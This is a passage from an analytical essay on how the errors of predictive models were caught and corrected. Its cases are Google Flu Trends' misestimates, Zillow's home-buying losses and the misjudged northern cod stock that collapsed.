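With 50 million candidates, some searches will match almost any short record by chance. The nine regions supplied 1,152 weekly figures. If those were independent, the best of 50 million random series would have a correlation of about 0.16 with them. But one week's flu level is close to the next week's, the regions tend to have epidemics at similar times, and the record covered only four winters. If the record contained the equivalent of 20 independent observations, the best random series would reach a correlation of about 0.9.

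Testing the model on new weeks protects well against pure coincidence, which rarely continues in new data, so the correlation of 0.97 is real evidence that the searches were related to flu. It is much weaker evidence that they were related to flu rather than to winter, because the new weeks covered another ordinary winter. The search "oscar nominations" ranked 81st, and searches about high school basketball were also in the top 100. The automatic cut-off after the top 45 excluded them, but a search about bronchitis could also have ranked high partly because of the season.

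Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an error. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are perfectly correlated with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

Ginsberg and colleagues warned that the system could give false alerts, for example if a popular cold remedy were recalled or if healthy people searched out of fear during a pandemic.

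### The missed first wave of 2009

The first serious failure was an underestimate. In late April 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) caused an outbreak in Queens, New York, and doctors' reports of flu-like illness jumped across much of the country. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the reports with Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3 percent of emergency department visits at the peak, while Google's highest estimate for the state was 1.4 percent. Nationally, Google's estimates included only about 3 percent of the illness above the normal level for the season.

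Olson and colleagues nevertheless found a high correlation between the national estimates and the CDC figures during this wave, because the two rose and fell together. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found a correlation of only 0.29 using a somewhat longer period that left out the two weeks with the most media coverage. Correlation is a poor test of a warning system because it can change this much with the choice of weeks.

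Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, traced much of the failure to the choice of searches. Almost half of the searches the model counted were about flu complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches than expected during the pandemic. The model was also trained only on winter epidemics, but the pandemic began in spring.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches, most of them directly about flu. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC figures for the first wave, but Google had fitted the model to that wave. The second wave, in the autumn, was a better test. The model followed it closely at the national level, but in New York City its estimates peaked three weeks too early.

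### The winter of 2012–13

The new model made its largest errors three years later. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues), Google's own account of the failure, gives these figures for the worst weeks.

| Week beginning | CDC figure | Google's estimate | Estimate divided by CDC figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.3 |
| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.9 |
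| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.3 |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.3 |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.2 |

The estimates were wrong about the direction as well as the level. They kept rising for three weeks after the epidemic had peaked.

Copeland and colleagues blamed media coverage, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu. Google knew that jumps in searches caused by news reports usually lasted three to seven days, so it had software to remove sudden jumps. But the software was not designed for heavy searching that continued all season.

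In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues doubted this explanation because the overestimates had started earlier. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and in the first week of 2012 the estimate was already about 65 percent above the CDC figure. They also argued that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic had probably received just as much coverage without causing such errors. That argument is weaker because Google had fitted the model to data from the bird flu scare and the start of the pandemic.

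They thought changes to Google's search service were partly responsible. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might go on to look up treatments. In February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. The model's errors were correlated with searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the list of searches in the model. It kept the list secret partly because searches for one of the terms had jumped after a newspaper printed it in 2008.

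Both explanations are probably partly right. Copeland and colleagues report that the same model, retrained on data up to 2012, would have estimated 8.21 percent for the worst week rather than 10.56 percent. Retraining would have allowed for gradual changes in how people searched, and would have removed about 40 percent of the error. The rest must have come from something the earlier data did not show, and the news coverage that winter is a plausible cause. Google had not retrained the 2009 model, although Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the company updated its models every year.

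Lazer and colleagues also criticized Google for ignoring the CDC's figures during the season. The model's errors lasted for weeks, so one week's error was a good predictor of the next week's. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google did.

### Combining searches with official figures

The simplest remedy is to subtract the latest known error. When Google completed its estimate for the week of 13 January, the newest CDC figure was for the week before, and Google's estimate for that earlier week had been 5.78 points too high. Subtracting this error from Google's new estimate of 10.56 percent gives 4.78 percent, close to the 4.52 percent the CDC later reported.

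More careful versions of this correction also worked well. Google changed its model in autumn 2013, but Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks. The average error that season was 0.21 points for Google alone, 0.23 for a model that used only past CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.09 for a model that combined the two. According to *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google's estimates to past official figures reduced the error by 16 to 53 percent.

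In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019), Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had judged the service too harshly. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so officials could not act on the final figures at the time. Excluding 2012–13, the average squared error of Google's estimates was still about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first releases. But correcting the estimates with the previous three weeks of data cut the squared error by 44 percent in ordinary seasons and by 89 percent in 2012–13. Including the corrected estimates also improved forecasts for the following four weeks by about a fifth.

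Katsikopoulos and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion by testing a much simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google. With the CDC's first releases instead of its final figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule can adapt to an epidemic at any time of year because it doesn't use data from past winters. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, a reply by another researcher, objects that simplicity is different from adaptability, and that large models can also adapt.

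These results are compatible, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested Google's uncorrected estimates. The searches contained useful information, but people needed the official figures to use it. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a model that combined the searches with the official figures and outperformed every earlier model based on Google searches, including Google's own.

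### Whether the errors did harm

Wrong estimates could have done harm. Copeland and colleagues wrote that health officials often use predicted flu levels to make far-reaching decisions, such as how much vaccine to stock and what to tell the public. Yet nobody seems to have documented a vaccine order, hospital staffing decision or public warning that went wrong because of Google's estimates.

The decisions most likely to have been influenced by Google's estimates came in January 2013, when Boston's mayor and the state of New York declared public health emergencies. But the epidemic really was severe, and Nextgov's *Google Flu Trends Wildly Overestimated This Year's Flu Outbreak* (2013) reports that hospitals in Chicago were struggling to keep up with emergency patients. News of the emergencies may even have raised Google's estimates, since it probably prompted more searches.

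Small harms could have gone unrecorded, such as a clinic paying for extra staff in late January because it believed the epidemic was still growing. Errors in Google's estimates could also pass into other researchers' forecasts. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes an entry in a flu forecasting competition that used those estimates in place of CDC figures that were not yet available.

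Overestimating a real epidemic also does fairly little harm, because it mostly encourages precautions that were sensible anyway. Missing the 2009 wave could have done much more. The wave was New York City's largest epidemic of the decade, and an official who had only Google's estimates would have seen a normal spring. But health departments had their own figures and noticed the mismatch immediately.

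### Why the check worked

Comparing Google Flu Trends with the CDC figures quickly revealed the discrepancy. WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013) was already discussing the "dramatic divergence" between them on 15 January, in the middle of the worst period. By 26 January, *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) had charted a gap of 6.3 points for the week ending 19 January.

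It was also largely independent. A news story can make a million healthy people search for flu, but far fewer of them will go to a doctor. Frightened people do visit doctors more readily, though, and Cook and colleagues suspected that this had raised the official figures slightly in spring 2009. Even so, the two sources only had to differ enough that comparing them would reveal a large error in one.

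Most importantly, officials kept collecting the doctors' reports and treating them as the standard. In early 2013 Lyn Finelli, the head of flu surveillance at the CDC, said she looked at Google Flu Trends all the time, but alongside the official systems. Ginsberg and colleagues had written from the start that their system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance. No rule automatically released money or vaccine when Google's estimate passed a threshold.

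The case is limited evidence about larger dangers because, although Google Flu Trends eventually covered 29 countries, officials did not trust it enough to act on it without a check. It is therefore consistent with the view that trust and wide use together can cause a catastrophe. It also supports the view that harm stays limited only where someone pays for a second measurement. In fisheries and welfare systems, evidence contradicting the models has sometimes come too late.

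The second measurement is hard to keep because a cheap and accurate model makes it seem unnecessary. If the CDC had closed its network of doctors in 2011, Google would have had no new data for retraining, and nobody would have had a national figure to compare with Google's estimates. Faster official counts may have been the better investment. Olson and colleagues found that New York City's emergency department reports were as timely as Google's estimates and more accurate.

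An independent measurement helps only if people use it to correct the model. CDC figures showed that Google Flu Trends persistently overestimated flu from August 2011, but Google did not change the model until two years later. Before the winter of 2012–13, the model's largest national error had been 1.13 percentage points, which looked small until Lazer and colleagues compared it with the low level of flu at the time.

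In October 2014 Google introduced a model that used CDC figures throughout the season (Stefansen, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, 2014). Kandula and Shaman found that it was not much better than the earlier versions. Google stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered its search data to the CDC and two university research groups (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

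## Zillow's home-price forecasts and a loss confined to one company

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses based on its own price forecasts and then had to sell them. The sale prices let it check the forecasts without paying for separate data, whereas Google's flu estimates could be checked only because health officials kept paying for doctors' reports. In 2021 the sale prices showed that Zillow had overpaid for thousands of homes, and it closed its home-buying business.

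The loss may have been confined to one company because of the size of Zillow's purchases, the money it had to lose and its freedom to stop buying. A model's lack of goals does not limit how many houses its owner buys, so this case is weak support for the view that models without goals do only limited harm.

### From a forecast to a cash offer

Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, let homeowners sell to Zillow for cash and avoid the months it often takes to find a buyer. Zillow then made repairs and put the house back on the market. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers".

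Zillow already published the Zestimate, an estimate of what a home is worth today. To make an offer, it also had to predict what the home would sell for three to six months later, and it told investors in November 2021 that the business depended on these forecasts (Zillow, 2021). The company aimed for an average result per home within 2 percent of breaking even.

Suppose Zillow expects to sell a house for $330,000 in four months, after spending $30,000 on repairs, upkeep and selling costs. It breaks even if it pays $300,000. If prices across the city turn out 3 percent lower than forecast, the house sells for about $320,000 and Zillow loses $10,000. It makes a similar loss on every other house it bought there at the same time.

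Zillow can also misjudge the value of a single house, for example by missing a damp basement. Such errors would cancel out over thousands of purchases if Zillow bought houses at random, but owners are more likely to accept its offers when they are too high.

### How an unbiased forecast loses money

Suppose 300 houses are each worth $300,000 to the company after costs. Its forecasts are right on average, though some are too low and others too high, so it offers $285,000 for 100 of the houses, $300,000 for another 100 and $315,000 for the rest. Owners know their houses better than the company does, so only 20 percent accept the low offer, while 50 percent accept the accurate one and 80 percent accept the high one.

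The company therefore buys 20 houses at $285,000, 50 at $300,000 and 80 at $315,000. It pays an average of $306,000 per house and loses an average of $6,000 on each. A test on all 300 houses would show no bias in the forecasts, because they are too high on average only for the 150 houses the company bought.

Lowering every offer by $6,000 does not fix the problem. In this example, each $1,000 taken off an offer reduces the acceptance rate by two percentage points, and the owners who still accept are even more likely to have received an offer that was too high. The table extends the example to several other policies. The last row covers the case where every owner accepts an offer of $330,000.

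| Policy | Houses bought | Average price paid | Average loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers equal to the forecast | 150 | $306,000 | $6,000 |
| Every offer cut by $6,000 | 114 | $301,900 | $1,900 |
| Every offer cut by $10,000 | 90 | $300,000 | None |
| Forecast errors half as large | 150 | $301,500 | $1,500 |
| Every offer raised by $15,000 | 230 | $318,300 | $18,300 |

To break even, the company has to cut its offers by $10,000 and buy 40 percent fewer houses. Halving the forecast errors cuts the loss by three-quarters. If the company raises every offer by 5 percent, it buys about 50 percent more houses, and its total loss rises from $900,000 to $4.2 million.

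### Evidence from home-buying companies

Economists call this problem adverse selection. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, looked for it in sales records from five American housing markets between 2013 and 2018. iBuyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers paid for similar houses, a discount of about $9,000. They resold for about 1.6 percent more than other sellers got. Before running costs, they therefore made money in those years, even though sellers could choose which offers to accept.

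iBuyers did so partly by avoiding houses that were hard to price. Buchak and colleagues used older sales to identify the houses that a simple pricing formula values badly, and found that iBuyers bought none from the hardest quarter. iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the relatively hard-to-price houses they did buy, which is good evidence that adverse selection cost them money.

The study also found that a house's recorded features, postcode and date of sale explained over 80 percent of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' houses, compared with 68 percent for other sales. The economists infer that iBuyers missed details that other buyers noticed, such as a view or a neglected house next door. This evidence is weaker, because iBuyers also preferred newer, more standard houses, whose prices any formula would predict better.

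An iBuyer cannot easily solve the problem by taking more time. In the economists' simulation, adding ten days to an iBuyer's purchase time cut its market share from about 5 percent to below 1 percent, because speed was the main advantage it offered sellers. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the economists, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5 percent can be enough to attract the owners of problem houses and make the business collapse.

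A booming market makes adverse selection worse. When houses sell within about 30 days, owners of good houses have little reason to accept a discount for a quick sale. In a simulation of such a market, roughly 80 percent of the houses an iBuyer judged sound and bought were in poor condition. The real market came close to these conditions in June 2021, when the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 percent of American metropolitan areas, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

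The simulation also implied that iBuyers would buy hardly any houses in these conditions, but they bought more than ever. Zillow (2021) counted 27,244 purchases by the four largest iBuyers in the third quarter, up from 14,961 in the second. The companies seem to have bought more houses by paying higher prices. The median markup between purchase and resale fell from 6.7 percent to 1.8 percent, and in Austin, Texas, the typical house sold at a loss of 7.7 percent.

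### The third quarter of 2021

Zillow told investors that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). For each home it sold, it bought more than three whose resale prices it did not yet know. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that its stock of homes grew from $0.49 billion at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021.

On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25 percent of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

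| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Write-down on homes owned at the end of September | $304 million |
| Further losses expected, mostly on homes not yet bought | $240–265 million |
| Expected closing costs, such as severance pay | $175–230 million |
| Cash and investments at the end of September | $3.2 billion |

A write-down is a charge that a company records when it expects to sell property for less than it has spent on it. The $304 million was about 7.5 percent of what Zillow's homes had cost. The further losses came from homes that Zillow had already contracted to buy but now expected to sell at a loss. These losses made up nearly half of the total expected on homes, and the decision to stop came too late to prevent them.

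Before Zillow announced the closure of its home-buying business, it had begun to market thousands of its homes to large landlords, according to Fortune's *Wall Street profits on Zillow’s woes by gobbling up starter homes* (2022). In February 2022, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that the homes were selling faster than expected and with better results per home than projected. It also expected the closure to bring in more cash than it used.

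The three charges in the table add up to between $719 million and $799 million, while Columbia Business School puts Zillow's losses at nearly $900 million. The higher figure probably includes losses from ordinary operations. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of 2021, and only $304 million of that came from the write-down.

### Whether managers overrode the model

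Barton blamed the forecasts, but shareholders who sued the company blame its managers. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) describes their claims. Zillow had told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month, and by early 2021 it was falling behind its rivals. The shareholders allege that it responded with "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the pricing algorithm's offers by up to 7 percent. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow publicly attributed the increase to better pricing models and strong demand.

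According to an outline of the amended complaint posted by Kessler Topaz (2026), a law firm for the shareholders, managers had decided that the model was pricing homes too low for the market. That belief was reasonable in the spring, since Zillow made an average of 5.76 percent on each home in the second quarter. This was far above its 2 percent limit and suggests that prices had risen faster than forecast. If managers raised offers for this reason, they were correcting the model by its latest known error, as researchers did with Google Flu Trends. But the flu errors persisted from week to week, whereas house prices stopped accelerating, so the correction made Zillow's offers worse.

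Zillow expected its result per home to fall from a gain of 5.76 percent in the second quarter to a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth, a change of about 11 to 13 points. The alleged increases were at most 7 percent, so roughly four points or more of that change must have come from something else, such as slower price growth or the cost of holding homes for longer.

If managers added the full 7 percent to every offer, then without the increases Zillow would have made between nothing and 2 percent per home, within its own target. If they added an average of 3 percent, it would still have lost 2 to 4 percent per home without them. How much of the loss can be attributed to the forecasts therefore depends largely on the size of the average increase. The shareholders point out that Zillow's average overpayment of 5 to 7 percent was close to the size of the increases, but this similarity does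 not prove that the increases caused the overpayment.

A shortage of builders also contributed. On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations and a lack of workers. The shareholders allege that Zillow made the backlog worse by cutting what it paid contractors. The longer a house waited for repairs, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price.

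The results of Zillow's main rival suggest that the market alone did not cause the loss. Opendoor (2021) bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter, over 50% more than Zillow, and reported a gross profit of $202 million. The comparison somewhat overstates Opendoor's advantage, because its profit came from the homes it sold, many of which it had probably bought earlier in the boom, and it still owned 17,164 homes at the end of September. In a 2022 revision of their study, Buchak and colleagues write that other iBuyers appeared to cut their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow kept expanding, but they decline to speculate about why Zillow did so.

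The two questions that separated the forecast's role from the city's at Grand Forks give a less certain answer here. A correct forecast would have prevented much of the loss if managers had followed it, but little if they had added 7 percent to it. In either case, different rules would have helped, even with the same forecasts. Zillow could have limited how many unsold homes it owned, or let purchases grow only as fast as sales confirmed its prices. The evidence against the company's rules is therefore stronger than the evidence against its model, even if the shareholders' most serious allegation proves false.

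No court has yet decided whether the shareholders' allegations are true. The 2024 order repeats them but only allows people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 to sue as a group. An appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025). In July 2026 the judge set the trial for September 2027, as listed on Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* page. The trial will concern whether Zillow misled investors, so it may not settle how much of the loss came from the model.

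A similar suit accused Opendoor of misleading investors about its pricing algorithm. A judge approved a $39 million settlement in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

### What limited the loss

Zillow discovered its error quickly because houses sell quickly. The iBuyers had typically held the homes they sold in the third quarter for 94 days, so a bad purchase in July showed up by October. But fast growth weakened this check. A company that buys at a steady rate never has more than about three months of purchases waiting to be sold. If it keeps doubling its purchases, most of its money is always in homes it has not yet sold.

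Zillow also owned the homes, so their falling value reduced its own profits. It had not sold anyone a security that depended on its forecasts. When Zillow overpaid for a house, the seller kept the excess, so the company lost more than society did. In 2008, by contrast, banks that had to sell spread their losses through a whole market.

Zillow owned few homes compared with the size of the market, so other buyers could absorb them. The four large iBuyers together accounted for 1.9 percent of American home sales in the third quarter. Their share was much higher in some places, including Phoenix (12.1 percent) and Greensboro, North Carolina (13.9 percent), and a rushed sale there could have pushed down prices for other owners. Zillow did not have to rush because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its advertising and other online services earned $130 million before tax in the quarter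 when Zillow Offers failed.

Finally, no law or contract obliged Zillow to make new offers, and its leaders could close the division without asking regulators or rivals to act with them. They also had a strong reason to close it, since every further mistake would cost shareholders money, and Barton was the largest individual shareholder. That incentive did not prevent the overpayment, but it helps explain why Zillow closed the business instead of adjusting the model and carrying on, an option Barton told investors he had rejected.

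None of these limits depended on how the model worked, and a larger business would have weakened several of them. If Zillow had bought 5,000 homes a month at $376,000 each, the typical iBuyer price, it would have spent about $5.6 billion a quarter. A 6 percent loss on those homes would have cost it roughly $340 million a quarter, more than twice what its online services earned. Zillow had also borrowed to buy homes, so if losses on that scale had used up its capital, its lenders would have borne the rest.

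## Fisheries and welfare cases in which correction came too late

Zillow ended its losses by closing one division and selling its houses. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in July 1992, but the stock kept shrinking for about three years, and the fishery stayed closed for 32 years. Welfare agencies in the Netherlands and Australia later repaid money they had wrongly demanded, but by then some families had broken up and some people had died.

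Almost everyone agrees that people can correct a model without goals once they find its error, but there is disagreement about how much of the harm correction can still undo. A natural system may have passed a threshold beyond which it doesn't return to its old state when the pressure on it stops. Harm to a person's life is hard to undo because the person can't get back the lost time.

### How scientists counted the cod

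Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Nobody can count them directly, so government scientists estimate the size of the stock from what boats have landed. Once boats have caught nearly all the surviving fish born in a given year, scientists can add those catches to an estimate of natural deaths to work out how many were alive earlier. Quotas depend on the estimate for the present, but Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, explains that the method works well for past years and badly for the present, because most of the fish now in the sea are still uncaught.

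To get that figure, the scientists judged whether the stock was growing from a research vessel's yearly trawl survey and from the commercial catch rate, which is how much the large offshore trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. In the model, twice the catch per hour meant about twice as many fish.

Harris found that the Canadian fleet became much more efficient between about 1980 and 1985, through experience and better equipment, and that scientists mistook the resulting higher catch rates for a sign of a larger stock. The Canadian record began only in 1978, so it was too short to reveal the mistake. The review panel later used different stretches of the record to estimate fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing was killing older cod, for 1988. At the government's target rate of 0.2, fishing removes about 18 percent of the fish in a year, and at a rate of 0.45 it removes about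 36 percent.

| First year of catch rates used | Estimated fishing mortality in 1988 |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.34 |
| 1980 | 0.38 |
| 1982 | 0.48 |
| 1985 | 0.57 |
| 1987 | 0.45 |

Adding more years of data made the estimate worse. The longest record produces the most reassuring estimate because it compares the skilled fleet of 1988 with the inexperienced fleet of 1978.

Harris concluded that fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977. An error of that size means the stock is roughly half what scientists believe. If boats land 240,000 tonnes and scientists think this is a fifth of the fish, they will estimate the stock at 1.2 million tonnes. If the catch is really two-fifths of the fish, the stock is only 600,000 tonnes.

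### Catch rates and crowded fish

Catch rates can also stay high while a stock shrinks, because trawlers go where the fish are. Suppose a million tonnes of cod are spread evenly over ten fishing grounds. Then half the cod die, and the rest gather on five of the grounds. Each of those five still holds 100,000 tonnes, so a skipper who knows where to go catches as much per hour as before. A survey that trawled at random would find half the grounds empty.

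Lilly, Shelton and colleagues (1999) report in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* that in the late 1980s and early 1990s the cod were increasingly concentrated towards the outer edge of the banks in autumn. They also cite a modelling exercise suggesting that this crowding could have inflated the results of the research survey, which was supposed to be the independent check. The survey had already given one reading that was far too high, in 1986, probably because the vessel sailed at a different time of year.

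There is little evidence that the crowding was the main cause of the collapse, though many accounts say it was. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock without commercial catch rates. Relying on them had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The more efficient fleet and the 1986 survey are better documented sources of error. Lilly and colleagues describe a third problem, in which each new year of data tended to lower the estimates for earlier years, for reasons nobody fully understands.

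The inshore fishery provided other evidence. Its crews used traps and nets near the coast and mostly had to wait for the cod to arrive. Between 1982 and 1986 their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes to 72,000, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Inshore fishermen said publicly that something was wrong with the stock. Harris thought scientists might have listened if they had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

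The inshore catch would have been an ambiguous warning, though. It recovered to 101,000 tonnes in 1988 and 113,000 in 1990, so anyone relying on it alone would have been reassured just before the stock collapsed.

### From estimates to quotas

The quota rose with the estimates. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, come from *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for Canada's Library of Parliament.

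| Year | Quota | Catch, Canadian and foreign |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1982 | 230 | 230 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |
| 1992 | 120 | Fishery closed in July |

The long-range forecasts were even higher. In 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies had already borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants, and the forecast gave them little reason to cut back. When the estimates later fell, thousands of jobs depended on a stock that had always been smaller than estimated.

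In January 1989, with better methods and two more years of data, government scientists advised that keeping to the target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000, saying this would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later Harris urged an immediate cut in fishing mortality, from at least 0.45 to 0.30 and then to 0.20. The minister accepted the basic principles of Harris's report but not a further cut in that year's quota.

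When a quota is cut more slowly than a stock shrinks, the fishery takes a larger share of the stock each year. Suppose a stock of 600,000 tonnes would grow by 100,000 tonnes a year without fishing. A fixed quota of 200,000 tonnes takes a third of the stock in the first year, 40 percent in the second, half in the third and two-thirds in the fourth. By the fifth year the quota equals the whole stock. A quota reset each year to 20 percent of the stock would leave more than 540,000 tonnes after four years. Lilly and colleagues cite simulations of the real fishery indicating that the gradual cuts turned what might have been a severe decline into a collapse.

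The two questions used to divide the blame at Grand Forks therefore have different answers before and after 1989. Earlier in the 1980s, quotas followed the scientists' estimates, and correct estimates would probably have kept catches much lower. From 1989 the government had a roughly correct estimate and chose to allow a larger catch than it implied. That choice was less reckless than it looks now, because the scientists had not predicted a collapse. Even Harris wrote in February 1990 that there was no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

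### Cold water, unreported catches and foreign fleets

The stock fell faster in its last years than the reported catches can explain. Lilly and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap. The decline may have been more gradual than the surveys suggested. Boats may have caught far more than they reported, or thrown away large numbers of small fish. Or many more cod may have died of natural causes, perhaps in a short burst in 1991.

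Cold water is the best-known natural explanation for the cod's decline. The sea was unusually cold in the early 1990s, and other species declined too, including American plaice, which boats had fished only lightly in the north. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, almost vanished from the northern part of the area. But Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) write that the cold water was patchy and left vast areas suitable for cod, and that careful analysts considered overfishing alone the best explanation. They add that cold water may have helped the trawlers by crowding the cod together.

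Underreporting certainly happened. Canada estimated from logbooks and patrols that European Community boats took 41,900 tonnes of northern cod just outside its 200-mile limit in 1991. The official European figure was about 40 percent lower.

The government's current model attributes a large share of the deaths to natural causes. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the natural death rate of cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, enough to kill 92 percent of them in a year. The model is designed to allow for unreported catches, but it is hard to identify the cause of unrecorded deaths thirty years later. Lilly and colleagues thought that misreporting was probably the main reason the catches and surveys did not match, and that nobody could measure the contribution of anything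 else without accurate catch figures. Fishing was most likely the main cause of the collapse, with cold water and scarce food making it worse. On any of these accounts, a stock kept twice as large would have had more fish left when conditions worsened.

Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, writes that work on the collapse raised troubling questions about political influence on scientific advice and about its integrity. If officials shaped the advice as well as the quotas, it is harder to separate the model's error from the government's.

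### What the closure cost

According to Emery, the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador, and was worth over $700 million to the Canadian economy in 1991. When the government closed the fishery, most people expected fishing to resume by 1994, according to the House of Commons fisheries committee. Instead the collapse spread to almost every other stock of groundfish, the species that live near the sea floor.

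The federal government began a support programme in 1994 with a budget of $1.9 billion, according to the House of Commons of Canada. Almost 28,000 of its clients lived in Newfoundland and Labrador, where about 60 percent of displaced workers had worked in processing plants rather than on boats. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador reported that many found other work, some in other fisheries, but that nearly a quarter of the people who came off the programme from late 1994 to spring 1996 later received social assistance.

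The programme was also supposed to shrink the fleet so that a recovered stock would not face the same fishing pressure again. More people qualified for income support than the government had expected, so it moved money from buying out licences to paying benefits. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, the programme retired 478 licences at a cost of $59.7 million. The Office judged in 1997 that significant overcapacity remained.

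Financial support kept households going but did not speed the cod's recovery. The stock reached its lowest point in 1995 and stayed low for the rest of the decade. Since 2004 fishing has killed less than 5 percent of the older fish each year, but natural causes have killed far more. The natural death rate has averaged 0.47 since 1995, which removes 37 percent a year. Capelin, which the cod eat, have still not returned to their level before 1991, and their scarcity accounts for most of the cod's estimated natural deaths since 2010. The stock had passed a threshold. Ending most fishing did not reverse the decline that fishing had caused, because the food supply had also changed.

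### The reopened fishery

The government lifted the closure in 2024. By the start of 2026 the spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) was about 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier. Emery gives 1.6 million tonnes for the early 1960s, so the stock is perhaps a third of its size then, though the two figures come from different models.

The 2026 assessment gives a 70 percent probability that the northern cod stock is in its "healthy zone". In June the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 tonnes to 59,000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) describes the new catch as 12 percent of the stock and credits years of science-based decisions.

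Measured against one fixed benchmark, the estimated northern cod stock nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* therefore overstates its case when it argues that the stock's new status comes largely from changes to the benchmarks and that the amount of cod has not meaningfully increased. But the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat partly agrees with Oceana Canada. It warns that scientists have revised the benchmarks downwards, so the stock's status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the amount of fish would justify.

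The data still conflict. Scientists tag cod and ask fishermen to return the tags, and the number returned helps show how heavily people are fishing. Returns have not risen with the catch, and nobody knows why. The scientists dropped all tagging data since 2020 because the data made the estimates unstable. The tags implied lighter fishing than the catches and surveys did, so dropping them was not obviously the optimistic choice, but it leaves the model with one fewer check. Scientists had also used the tags to estimate recreational catches, which the government does not measure directly.

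Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had recommended holding the total catch, including recreational fishing, at 42,867 tonnes until the stock's growth had lasted longer. According to the assessment, the stock would then have a 36 percent chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026. A catch 50 percent larger, close to what the government has now allowed, would raise that chance to 44 percent and the chance of falling back into the "critical zone" from 3 to 5 percent. If these estimates are right, the risk is far smaller than in 1989, when boats were taking about a third of the older fish each year. The estimates were the problem in the 1980s too, but scientists now publish their uncertainty with their advice.

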